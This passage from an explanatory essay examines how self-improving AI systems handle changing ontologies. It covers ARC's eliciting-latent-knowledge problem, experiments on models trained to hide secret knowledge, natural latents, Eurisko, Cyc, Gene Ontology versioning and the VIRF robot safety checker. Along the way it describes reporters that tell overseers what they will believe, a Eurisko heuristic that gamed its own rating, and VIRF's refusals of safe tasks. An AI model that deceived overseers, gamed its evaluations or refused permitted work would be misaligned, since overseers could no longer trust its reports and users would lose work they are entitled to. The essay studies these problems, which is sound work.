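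ARC looked for training data that would separate the two. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. These labels would rule out a simulator of an ordinary viewer, but not a simulator of a very careful viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more science so that they could label harder cases. But training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training an assistant to explain it, so the predictor could still model things that people don't understand well enough to label.

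In the most ambitious proposal, people would adopt the network of variables that predicts best. But this network may not contain "diamond" or "robber". People would then have an ontological crisis of their own, because they could make excellent predictions but couldn't label anything except the observations.

Since the two reporters can behave identically in training, Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties based on a reporter's internal workings. A penalty on length seems to favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But only the translator gets longer as the predictor's variables move further from everyday concepts. Suppose the simulator needs a million parameters, and each layer of physics between the predictor's variables and everyday objects adds 300,000 to the translator. The translator is then shorter than the simulator with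 three layers, at 900,000 parameters, but longer with four, at 1.2 million. A penalty that produced an honest reporter for the first version of a self-improving system could therefore produce a dishonest one for a later version.

Another penalty would discourage the reporter from using results that the predictor computes late, such as the finished video. But a robber might first tamper with the camera so well that no viewer could ever detect a theft. The predictor would then have computed what people will believe before computing whether the robber will take the diamond. A reporter could avoid the penalty by stopping there and answering "It is in the vault." ARC found a penalty on computing time the most promising, because the translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already done. This penalty might work if the training questions were hard enough to make simulating a person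 take a lot of computation, but ARC could not say how to choose such questions.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. The paper calls an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would make a mistake in some other situation. A training method that looks only at behaviour and has no preference among agents that perform equally well may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible simulates the evaluator.

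The theorem shows that honesty is not certain, but it gives no probability of failure and doesn't cover methods that examine or penalise what happens inside the network. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so honesty isn't guaranteed even when the two ontologies match. They point out that if a question is about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

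Experiments have made more progress, but on easier versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained language models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A second model then tried to discover the secret. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Qwen3 models, which learned in training to conceal what they knew about sensitive topics. The best ways to get correct answers were to write the beginning of the model's reply, show it examples, and train it further for honesty. These methods also worked on larger models. But people could state and check the hidden facts in both studies, so neither tests whether such methods can recover a fact that the model represents with concepts people lack.

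*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way around the limits of human evaluators. During training, the model learns to answer under evaluators of differing quality. After training, developers ask it to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. This could work if the model generalizes to an evaluator who knows everything the model has learned. But it could also generalize to an extremely careful person with ordinary human concepts, which would make it the same simulator that passed ARC's harder tests.

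Lang and Forré suggest interpreting people's ratings in the light of what they believed. In their model, a person describes an event by the strength of several features and values it by adding them up. If *b<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the person believes feature *i* to be present and *r<sub>i</sub>* is how much the person values it, the rating is

$$\text{rating}=\sum_i b_i\,r_i.$$

For the robot hand, suppose the features are "grasps the ball" and "is near the ball". A viewer who wrongly thinks the hand has grasped the ball believes both features are present and gives a rating of 1. The same viewer gives 0 when the hand is clearly beside the ball. The first rating implies *r*<sub>grasp</sub> + *r*<sub>near</sub> = 1 and the second implies *r*<sub>near</sub> = 0, so the system can infer that the viewer values grasping without any example of a successful grasp. Matching the ratings to what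 really happened would instead have produced two contradictory ratings for a hand near the ball.

In general, the ratings determine what a person values if the beliefs behind them vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The designers don't need to know the person's exact features. They can use a larger set if a linear map can translate it into the person's features in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré propose getting such a set from a large pretrained model, but have not tested this. The original question remains open for a successor with a very different ontology, because such a map may not exist.

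### Can a translator come with a guarantee?

An online response to the ARC report argues that no automatic method can learn a translator from a limited set of easy questions and also guarantee its safety. Such a method would produce a reporter that never answered "yes" when the truth was "no", and that answered "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy set. The designers could add that case to the training data and run the method again. If they could always find a predictor whose calculations made another step possible, they would stop only when the reporter answered every case correctly.

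According to the response, this is implausible. Some cases would be so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them, and how they revised them would depend on what they cared about. But the training data contain only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where the reporter could have learned people's values.

Commenters criticized the repetition. One pointed out that a method could gain a new case in every round without learning anything. For instance, a document classifier could handle documents with one extra space at the end, then two, then three, and never reach a hard one. Others objected that repeated training can't extract more information than the first examples contained. Small errors would also accumulate. If each round has an independent 1 per cent chance of adding a false "yes", the data are more likely than not to contain one after 69 rounds.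 Another commenter suggested letting the reporter answer "unclear" and having the system choose only plans with a clear outcome.

These objections seem right about the repetition, and the response offers no formal proof. They still leave open the question of when a reporter should stop extending a concept. Suppose a system has learned that moving or rotating an object doesn't change what it is, and it considers a plan that turns objects into their mirror images. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, but a mirror-image patient would starve despite having healthy organs, because the body's molecules would no longer fit those in food. An examiner who asked only whether the organs were healthy would be told, truthfully, that they were. To know that the change is harmless for diamonds and fatal for patients, the system has to know what people want from each.

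### Concepts that different ontologies share

Translation would be much easier if different minds tended to use the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Christiano and colleagues were less confident. They worried most about a system whose reasoning is so messy that people can't recognise any concepts in it, rather than one with new physics.

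Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that another agent's model contains her concept. They represent a concept by a *latent*, a variable that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two observable parts of the world and Λ a latent. Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

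The left equation, *mediation*, means that once an agent knows Λ, learning about one part gives no further information about the other. The right equation, *redundancy*, means that either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

When a gas in a closed container has settled to an even temperature, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature almost exactly (redundancy). Once the temperature is known, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion gives almost no information about those in the other (mediation). Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

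Now suppose Bob makes the same predictions about the two portions but explains them with latents Alice has never heard of. If Bob's latents also satisfy mediation, he must be able to compute the temperature from them. Otherwise, at least two temperatures would be possible for some values of his latents. Bob could then determine the true temperature from either portion and learn something new about the other, which contradicts mediation.

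Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob may use a complete record of *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent, because given that record, *X*<sub>1</sub> provides no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice can therefore be sure that he can compute her concept only if it is computable from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone. The same argument applies to *X*<sub>2</sub>, and these two requirements together are redundancy. So if Alice's latent satisfies mediation, translation is guaranteed if and only if that latent is natural.

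The theorem still holds approximately when mediation and redundancy are only approximate. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Unless the bias is close to one half, both batches nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails. On average, knowing either batch leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

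### Do the assumptions hold for a successor?

In a self-improving system, Alice could be the present version and Bob a successor. A better successor will make some different predictions, but the theorem assumes only that the two agree about *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Classical and quantum physics make almost the same predictions about thermometers in a warm room, so temperature is a good candidate for a concept that survives the change of theory, even though they disagree about atoms.

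Two agents may have very different natural latents even when their predictions are almost the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents watching a line that carries million-bit messages. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup>, about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is tiny for a million-bit message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common.

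Some commenters thought this was no great loss, since two agents who disagree about whether a line works have very different models of the world. They also expected a realistic agent to consider both possibilities separately, with a concept for each. That reply seems fair when the agents can test the line, because one message would settle the matter. It is less reassuring if they disagree about something nobody can test before acting. The post also gives a repair that constructs the latents differently and limits how far apart they can be, but the limit weakens as the number of observables grows.

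*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* considers two minds that each look for the shortest description of the same data, instead of two minds that share predictions. If both minds' categories meet conditions similar to mediation and redundancy, a short program can compute either mind's categories from the other's. This version suits a successor that inherits its predecessor's records, because both then have the same data to describe. A successor that has deleted those records would have to rely on the version based on shared predictions.

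The agents must also divide the world into the same observable parts. In a video of a kitchen, the first and second halves of the film share the furniture and the people in the room, while the left and right halves of the picture share the lighting and the time of day. An agent that divides the video by time will therefore find different natural latents from one that divides it by space. A successor with new sensors may not have the old observables.

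Mediation has to hold in Bob's model as well as Alice's. It could fail if Bob's latents leave out something that both observables depend on. It can also hold unhelpfully, since a neural network might satisfy it by predicting one portion of the gas directly from a record of the other. Bob can compute the temperature from that record, just as anyone could from a thermometer reading. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it in a network with billions of parameters. Wentworth and Lorell agree that agents still have to discover which words refer to which latents, and that this is hard.

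Suppose the designers want the system to recognise diamonds, and the only alternative is cubic zirconia, a common imitation. Zirconia is more than one and a half times as dense as diamond and conducts heat far worse, so a measurement of either density (*X*<sub>1</sub>) or heat conduction (*X*<sub>2</sub>) is enough to identify the stone, whereas a photograph is not. The errors in the two measurements are also unrelated. "Diamond or zirconia" is therefore a natural latent, and any successor that explains both measurements must have a way to compute it.

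However, the guarantee covers only situations like those in which the two versions agreed, where nobody had tampered with the instruments. In those situations, "the stone is diamond" and "both instruments read as they would for diamond" are true in exactly the same cases. The two latents therefore contain the same information, and the theorem provides no way to distinguish them. If a successor learns to rig both instruments, only the first will still match the designers' goal. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator.

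Values fit the conditions less well than materials do. Some preferences probably come close. If someone has drunk tea every morning for years, either half of the record shows that they prefer it to coffee, and the preference explains most of what the halves have in common. But if nobody has yet decided whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, no observation will show the answer. And an agent could find every natural latent in a kitchen without learning which of them matter. A commenter on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* similarly objects that real agents have an endless supply of latents and the theory doesn't single out the important ones. Designers could use natural latents for many of the concepts in a goal, but they would still have to specify the goal themselves.

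### Asking people

When a goal becomes ambiguous, a system could ask its designers what they meant, but it would only need to ask if the ambiguity affected what it does. The mass maximiser could go ahead with a plan that was best for both rest mass and relativistic mass. If the best plan depended on which kind of mass was meant, it would describe the plans and wait for an answer.

But the instruction "ask the designers" also depends on an ontology. If the system defines people as things made of indivisible atoms, and then finds only quantum fields, it can't identify anyone to ask, so it can't get help correcting its definition.

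The designers could end this regress by naming a channel instead of people, so that the system obeys whatever is typed on a particular keyboard. But the goal would then depend on a sensor again, and the system could press the keys itself. The designers could also define the people to ask as the causes of the system's code. This works for the first version, but after a hundred self-changes, most of the code will have come from earlier versions of the system. Natural latents may help, since a person's face or voice alone is usually enough to identify them. A good imitation of both would still fool the system, as it would a friend.

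It is safer to ask people before each change, while the old definition still applies. The current version would show them its successor's ontology and ask them to confirm that "person", "diamond" and "spark" still refer to the right things. This stops the regress as long as people can understand what they are confirming.

Conitzer doubts that they always could. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which AI should begin to improve itself recursively. Their suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to guarantees against space probes that take over most of the universe. Conitzer concluded that the members were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels. At the lowest, AI becomes far better at what it does today, such as proving theorems and breaking into computers. At the middle, it also acts directly in the physical world and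 builds its own factories, but people can still follow its reasoning. At the highest, it conceives of the world in a way that people cannot grasp.

At that level, asking people would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but it knows nothing about countries. Even after the move, it would understand little of what had happened and nothing of the alternative. An AI system that sincerely wanted people's opinion might be in the owner's position.

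One reply is that people, unlike dogs, can use language, mathematics and experiments to understand anything eventually, however slowly. Conitzer is not so sure, and thinks quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can understand intuitively. People can predict the result of any given experiment, but they may fail to see what the theory makes possible, like the alien who never thinks of the wheel.

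Christiano and colleagues give a reason for more hope. Checking a translation into a new ontology could be much easier than inventing that ontology. Suppose aliens who are simulating our universe handed us their program. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules for themselves, but with the program in front of them, they might recognise within a few years which parts correspond to tables, people and diamonds.

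Even so, the reply works only if people have time to understand each new ontology. If they need a month for each and the system adopts one a day, they will have understood about twelve of 365 after a year. Either the system waits for them, which removes most of the benefit of rapid self-improvement, or they approve changes they don't understand. Conitzer expects strong pressure towards approval. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an opaque program that labels the defendant high-risk, and thinks people would find it even harder to resist the arguments of a superhuman AI.

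A system could answer its own questions faster with a learned model of people. But the accuracy of such a model is in doubt, as Conitzer points out, and no one can yet simulate a person faithfully enough to replace it. The model would also give the answers people would give based on what they already understand, as the human simulator does.

People may not need to understand the whole of a new ontology. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and argue that honest answers to these may be enough to define an acceptable goal. But people have to think of the right questions. The kitchen robot's owners could get true answers about sparks, fires and cold meals and still not learn about the fumes from a plastic lid, because they never asked about them.

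## How have systems built on hand-written ontologies fared?

Designers who write an ontology by hand can include only what they think of. People have built systems on such ontologies for mathematics, common sense, biology and robotics, and their experience shows which errors occur in practice and who finds them.

### AM and Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that did simple research in mathematics. As Lenat describes in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing what to study next. One heuristic, for instance, might suggest generalising a concept that had proved useful. Within an hour AM had rediscovered hundreds of well-known concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers and the fact that every number has only one factorisation into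 primes.

AM could add concepts to its vocabulary but could not discover powerful new heuristics. When it moved from sets to numbers, it kept using heuristics meant for sets and largely stopped making discoveries. Lenat then built Eurisko, which could also study and rewrite its heuristics. This was much harder than he had expected, and the difficulty suggested a new explanation of AM's early success. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes much of that success to the way AM represented its concepts.

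AM represented each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by changing old ones slightly. For example, a Lisp program can count two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. Removing the condition about first items turns this into a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is a step from lists to numbers.

Small changes like this often produced meaningful mathematics because Lisp's basic operations are close to the foundations of mathematics. But each heuristic was a large block of Lisp code, and a small change usually turned it into nonsense. Lenat therefore divided each heuristic among dozens of labelled *slots*, such as those for its conditions and its actions, so that a change to one slot usually made sense. A 1983 summary quoted in *Doug Lenat* (2023) describes finding a suitable representation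 as being as serious a bottleneck as getting knowledge from people into the machine. By then, Lenat and Brown were trying to get Eurisko to add its own slots as it entered new subjects.

If they were right, a fixed representation can hold a system back even when it contains no false axiom and can express every idea the system needs, because it makes some ideas easy to reach and others very hard. No observation contradicts the representation, and the only symptom is that discoveries become rarer. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) accepts the diagnosis and credits Lenat with showing that the form and meaning of a program's expressions must be closely coupled. But the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why it succeeded and why it stopped. The diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from a few people's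 experience with two programs.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the 1981 championship of Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship involved about fifty factors, such as armour, fuel and weapons. Lenat entered a fleet he had designed with Eurisko and won.

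One of Eurisko's heuristics earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Because heuristics could also rewrite any safeguard, Lenat added a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This layer locked part of the machinery for judging changes, but Eurisko could still revise its description of its subject.

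### Cyc

Eurisko eventually stopped producing new ideas too. Lenat concluded that such programs stall because they have too little knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc to give a machine common sense. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the plan was for people to enter millions of facts and rules by hand until the system could learn by reading and by running its own scientific experiments. Lenat (1995) gives examples of these entries, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

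Statements like these are hard to keep consistent. For example, the statement that Dracula is a vampire conflicts with the statement that there are no vampires. In classical logic a single contradiction makes everything provable, as it did for the Gödel machine with the sparking grape. Cyc's builders gave up on making the whole knowledge base consistent and divided it into *microtheories*, contexts whose statements share some assumptions. Statements within one microtheory have to agree, but two microtheories may contradict each other. One about Bram Stoker's novel can contain vampires while one about biology rules them out. A microtheory can also inherit statements from a more general one, so nobody has to repeat in every context that people must be awake to eat.

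Suppose the kitchen robot has a microtheory of everyday cooking in which only Metal sparks, and another of microwave physics in which halved grapes spark. No proof can combine the two, so the contradiction doesn't spread. But separating them doesn't settle which is right, and the robot still has to choose one for its plan to heat grapes. If it chooses the cooking microtheory, it can prove that the plan is safe. Cyc's microtheories mainly have in common a language and a way of connecting contexts, which together are much like the meta-ontology that ARIA is now looking for.

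According to Liu's critical retrospective, *Cyc*, Lenat's project accumulated 30 million rules over 40 years, using $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and says the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse.

Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a question in plain English, and the system was supposed to give its chain of reasoning for each patient it chose. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that mainly showed the need for frameworks beyond logic. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*,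 is more favourable. He thinks someone still has to do what Lenat attempted, though he doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed online about whether Cyc had been worth building. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had then wasted his life on Cyc. He argued that the words in a database do little without the hidden mental machinery that people use to understand them. Hanson replied that Lenat had learned from Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He expected later projects to import Cyc's knowledge, since programs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before programs able to use ordinary human writing.

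That expectation was not met, because today's language models learned mostly from ordinary writing. Hanson was more accurate about the importance of knowledge, since these models depend on enormous amounts of text, though people did not have to enter that knowledge by hand.

Cyc's failure is weaker evidence against a *fixed* ontology than it may seem, because its builders changed the representation language whenever it could not easily express something they wanted to say. Cyc tested whether people could write down enough common sense for a machine to take over the work, and after 2,000 person-years they had not.

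### The Gene Ontology

Biology offers a better test of freezing an ontology, because thousands of researchers have used old copies of one that other people kept correcting. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes do, with terms like "cell cycle" and relations between them, such as one process being part of another. *Annotations* link the terms to particular genes, so they work much like bridging rules.

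Researchers use the Gene Ontology mostly for enrichment analysis. Suppose one gene in a hundred is labelled with the term "response to interferon-gamma", and a laboratory finds 300 genes whose activity changes in people with influenza. By chance, about three of them would have the label. If 20 do, the response probably plays a part in the illness. If the ontology lacks the term, or too few genes are labelled with it, the analysis will not find the response, however good the measurements are.

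Biologists had known since 1981 that the body responds to infection by producing interferon-gamma. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) found in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* that the Gene Ontology had no term for cells' response to interferon-gamma until March 2008. Up to 2011, only 15 genes were annotated with the term, and only two of these were among the 967 genes in the influenza data they analyzed. In 2012 the number rose to 87, and from then on the analysis detected the response. It had failed to do so until 2008 because the term was missing, and for about four more years because too few genes were annotated with it.

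Tomczak and colleagues repeated 104 disease analyses with versions of the ontology from 2004 to 2015, during which it grew from 16,139 terms to 40,810. To measure how well two analyses agreed, they divided the number of terms found by both by the number found by at least one, so identical results score 1. With the 2004 ontology and the 2015 annotations, which link terms to genes, the median score against the latest results was 0.27. With the 2015 ontology and annotations from before 2010, it was 0.1 or lower. Old annotations therefore reduced agreement even more than an old list of terms did. A designer who fixed only the vocabulary and axioms, and let the bridging rules improve, might avoid much of this loss.

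Many researchers were using old copies without knowing it. *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (Wadi et al., 2016) examined 25 web-based tools and 3,879 publications that cited them. Nine of the tools had annotations less than six months old, but ten, including the very popular DAVID, were at least five years out of date, and 67 per cent of the publications cited severely outdated tools. Outdated software captured only 26 per cent of the biological processes and pathways that current resources identified. According to *GOATOOLS*, the number of human biological processes in the ontology rose from 6,509 in 2009 to 14,735 in 2016.

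An old copy can also produce findings that later disappear. *FunSet* analysed one list of suspected cancer genes with data from 2013 and again with data from 2018. The 2018 analysis found 630 significant terms, including 364 that the 2013 analysis had missed. But 64 of the roughly 330 terms from the 2013 analysis were no longer significant.

Readers of a published analysis usually can't detect the problem. In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) checked 235 analyses in articles from 2019 and found that only 18 reported which version of the gene sets they had used. If someone discovers an error in the ontology, they therefore can't tell which of the other 217 results it affects.

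The loss may be smaller than these figures suggest. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* describes an earlier study in which results were surprisingly stable as long as a similar term counted as a match. If an analysis returns "immune response" with an old version and "response to interferon-gamma" with a new one, a biologist may still draw roughly the right conclusion from the old result. The review also notes that most such studies do not separate the effect of the ontology from that of the annotations. On the other hand, all of these studies compare old versions with newer ones that are themselves incomplete. In the 2015 data that Tomczak and colleagues used, a third of human protein-coding genes had no annotations.

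Recent corrections to the Gene Ontology have mostly removed terms. In the three years to July 2025, it gained 768 terms and lost 4,173, about a tenth of the total, as Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. Some of the removed terms described the results of experiments instead of natural processes, and others classified a single molecule's activity as a whole biological process. When the editors retired several terms for proteins that bind to histones, which package DNA, people had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. The editors point to replacement terms where they exist and keep dated copies of every release, so researchers can repeat an old analysis or rerun it with the current version. A robot with a frozen ontology would need people to discover the errors in it and then do the same work.

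### A safety ontology for a household robot

A 2026 system called VIRF applies a hand-checked ontology to almost the same problem as the kitchen robot's. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a language model plan household tasks and an automated reasoner check each plan against safety axioms. One axiom defines unsafe use of a microwave:

$$\mathrm{UnsafeMicrowaveUse}\equiv\mathrm{Microwave}\sqcap\exists\,\mathrm{hasState}.\mathrm{On}\sqcap\exists\,\mathrm{contains}.(\exists\,\mathrm{hasMaterial}.\mathrm{Metal}).$$

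Here ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "at least one". A microwave is in unsafe use if it is on and contains at least one thing made of metal.

Suppose someone asks for hot soup and the planner proposes to put the pot in the microwave and switch it on. The checker simulates the plan on a copy of its description of the kitchen. After each step it updates the copy, and the reasoner tests whether anything now fits the definition of a hazard. Another axiom implies that every pot is metal, so the plan fails the check at the step that switches the microwave on.

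The checker can return three verdicts. If a plan is *safe*, the robot may carry it out. If it is *unsafe*, the planner receives a report naming the dangerous step and the axiom and facts responsible, and either revises the plan or refuses the task. In the soup example, the revised plan is to pour the soup into a glass bowl. If the verdict is *unknown* because the checker lacks a fact it needs, the system asks the user, adds the answer to its description and tries again.

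The axioms came from about 40 safety documents, such as food safety guides and fire department advice. A language model drafted each axiom and cited the sentences that supported it. Three experts then reviewed 124 drafts in two days. They accepted 63 unchanged, corrected 29 and rejected 32, which left 92. Some drafts repeated existing rules, some were irrelevant, and some contained hazards that the model had made up. The experts narrowed others, for example from all liquids to flammable ones.

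This is far quicker than writing an ontology from nothing, and every axiom comes with its evidence. But the figures count only the errors that the experts caught, and any they missed become permanent once the ontology is frozen. Wu and colleagues give as background knowledge the axiom that every pot is metal, which is false of glass and ceramic pots. This axiom makes the robot too cautious about what it puts in the microwave. If another rule used it to decide what can go on a hot stove, the robot might crack a glass pot.

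Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 simulated kitchen tasks from SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and unsafe instructions for robots. They first corrected some of the tasks and their labels, and they used Google's Gemini 2.5 as the planner. All figures in the table are percentages.

| System | Plans with a hazardous action | Goal conditions met | Safe tasks refused | Unsafe tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
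| Planner alone | 11.9 | 56.8 | 16.5 | 32.7 |
| Planner that reasons step by step | 9.8 | 59.1 | 14.4 | 35.4 |
| Planner with a second model as critic | 7.6 | 57.3 | 18.9 | 28.6 |
| Planner with all rules in its instructions | 0.9 | 70.5 | 21.4 | 13.3 |
| VIRF, rejection without explanation | 0.0 | 63.4 | 33.0 | 15.9 |
| VIRF, document axioms only | 11.0 | 57.8 | 15.5 | 31.9 |
| VIRF, hand-written rules only | 1.0 | 70.4 | 23.7 | 19.5 |
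| VIRF, complete | 0.0 | 77.3 | 20.2 | 12.1 |

The complete system produced no hazardous plans and met the most goal conditions, with an average of 1.1 corrections per completed task. Its explanations helped, since the version that rejected plans without explaining why gave up on a third of the safe tasks. But most of the gain in safety came from the rules and did not require a reasoner. Giving the planner the rules in plain English cut its hazard rate from 11.9 to 0.9 per cent. Formal checking removed the remaining hazards, about two plans in 210 tasks.

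The 92 axioms from documents made surprisingly little difference on their own. The hazard rate was 11.0 per cent with them, while a much shorter list of hand-written rules reduced it to 1.0 per cent. This is partly because about 45 per cent of the benchmark's hazards involve throwing, breaking, dropping or dirtying something, the actions that the first four hand-written rules classify as dangerous. The axioms from documents include rules about bleach, raw meat and children, but the simulator contains no raw meat or children.

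Some hand-written rules are also much too broad. One forbids putting any mug or cup in a microwave because it might have metal parts, such as a gold rim, so it rules out even plain mugs. Another treats a kettle on a stove burner as a danger, although many kettles are made for stoves. Rules like these probably account for some of the safe tasks that VIRF refused.

A hazard rate of zero therefore has to be read together with the number of refusals. With a small planner, Qwen-7B, VIRF also produced no hazardous plans, but it refused 97.9 per cent of the safe tasks and completed none. With the larger Qwen-72B, 1.3 per cent of the plans contained a hazardous action. VIRF carries out only plans that its checker has approved, so the checker evidently misses some hazards that the test counts. Even on tasks of exactly the same kind, a system that failed 1.4 per cent of the time would have about a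 one in twenty chance of getting through 210 tasks without a failure.

### Missing facts and missing hazards

The main test also did not measure how well the robot recognises its surroundings, because a person had corrected the description of every kitchen before the checker received it. In a separate test on 30 scenes, VIRF's own camera system scored 76.3 per cent for identifying objects, on a measure that penalises both missing objects and reporting ones that are not there. A more conventional system scored 35.8 per cent. Wu and colleagues warn that the camera system may confuse clear plastic with glass, and that overlooking one chemical bottle could prevent the checker from detecting a catastrophic danger.

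VIRF was tested with three serious errors in the description of the scene: a plate labelled as both plastic and metallic, a spray bottle whose contents were marked as unknown, and a knife missing from a task that involved slicing a tomato. It avoided a hazardous plan every time. But these errors are easy to notice, because they create a contradiction, an explicit "unknown" or a plan that cannot go ahead. If the description had left out a bottle of bleach beside the ammonia, there would have been no such sign of an error.

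VIRF uses the *open-world assumption*, which treats a statement the system cannot prove as unknown. Under the *closed-world assumption*, which many databases and planning programs use, such a statement counts as false. Suppose a bottle contains a flammable liquid, but the robot has no information about the contents. A closed-world program would conclude that the liquid is not flammable and might put the bottle next to a flame. An open-world program would draw no conclusion, so the robot could ask what the bottle contains.

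The assumption works only for questions that the ontology can express and that the designers have programmed the system to check. VIRF has a rule that classifies a running microwave as dangerous if it contains an object of unknown material. Without that rule, the reasoner would find no hazard, because it could not prove that the object was metal.

A hazard missing from the ontology is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cat in a microwave. The system may correctly identify the cat and detect that the microwave is on, but without an axiom that defines this as dangerous, it will not report a hazard. They expect their documents to supply a general rule against living things in microwaves, which would also cover dogs and hamsters. General rules like this cover objects that nobody listed, but only for kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

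The checker's last step is in effect a closed-world one. Let *K* be everything in its ontology and its description of the kitchen. Under the open-world assumption,

$$K\nvdash\mathrm{Hazard}\quad\text{does not imply}\quad K\vdash\neg\,\mathrm{Hazard},$$

or, failing to prove a hazard does not amount to proving that there is none. Yet VIRF approves a plan when the reasoner finds no listed hazard. It could demand a positive proof of safety instead, as Guaranteed Safe AI would, but then the designers would have to write down everything that makes a plan safe. The robot would also refuse or ask about many more tasks, when it already refuses a fifth of the safe ones.

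VIRF can add facts about a kitchen while it runs, but it cannot change its safety axioms. Wu and colleagues consider this a major limitation and propose that a future version learn from accidents. For example, if a tall glass tipped over, a language model would draft a general rule about top-heavy objects, and a reasoner or a human expert would check the rule before it entered the ontology. A reasoner would catch rules that contradict the existing axioms, but it would miss false rules that are consistent with them, and it might reject a true rule that conflicts with a mistaken axiom. The system could also learn only from failures that the robot can detect, such as a glass on its side.

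## What should stay fixed while a system improves itself?

VIRF's designers could lock its safety axioms because they had written them down. Most self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 have no axioms. Instead, a language model rewrites its own prompts, tools or code, a test scores each new version, and the next round starts from the better ones. People usually keep the evaluator fixed. Even Eurisko depended on an evaluator outside the program. Ren and colleagues recount Schmidhuber's criticism that it succeeded largely because its user interpreted the results and removed unproductive heuristics by hand.

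A fixed evaluator can make an error permanent, much as an axiom can. A test that counts only hot meals won't reveal the wear on the robot's arm, however many rounds the search runs, because the search compares versions only by their scores.

A false axiom limits what the system can believe, so the robot cannot consider that its arm might wear out. A bad test, by contrast, affects only which changes survive, and the language model inside the system may still correctly predict that arms wear out. A false axiom can also combine with true ones to prove falsehoods about other subjects, whereas a faulty test of one task leaves the tests of other tasks unaffected. People can therefore replace a bad evaluator without translating the system's beliefs, if they notice the fault.

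### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known system to replace Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the resulting agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive too, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one several changes later.

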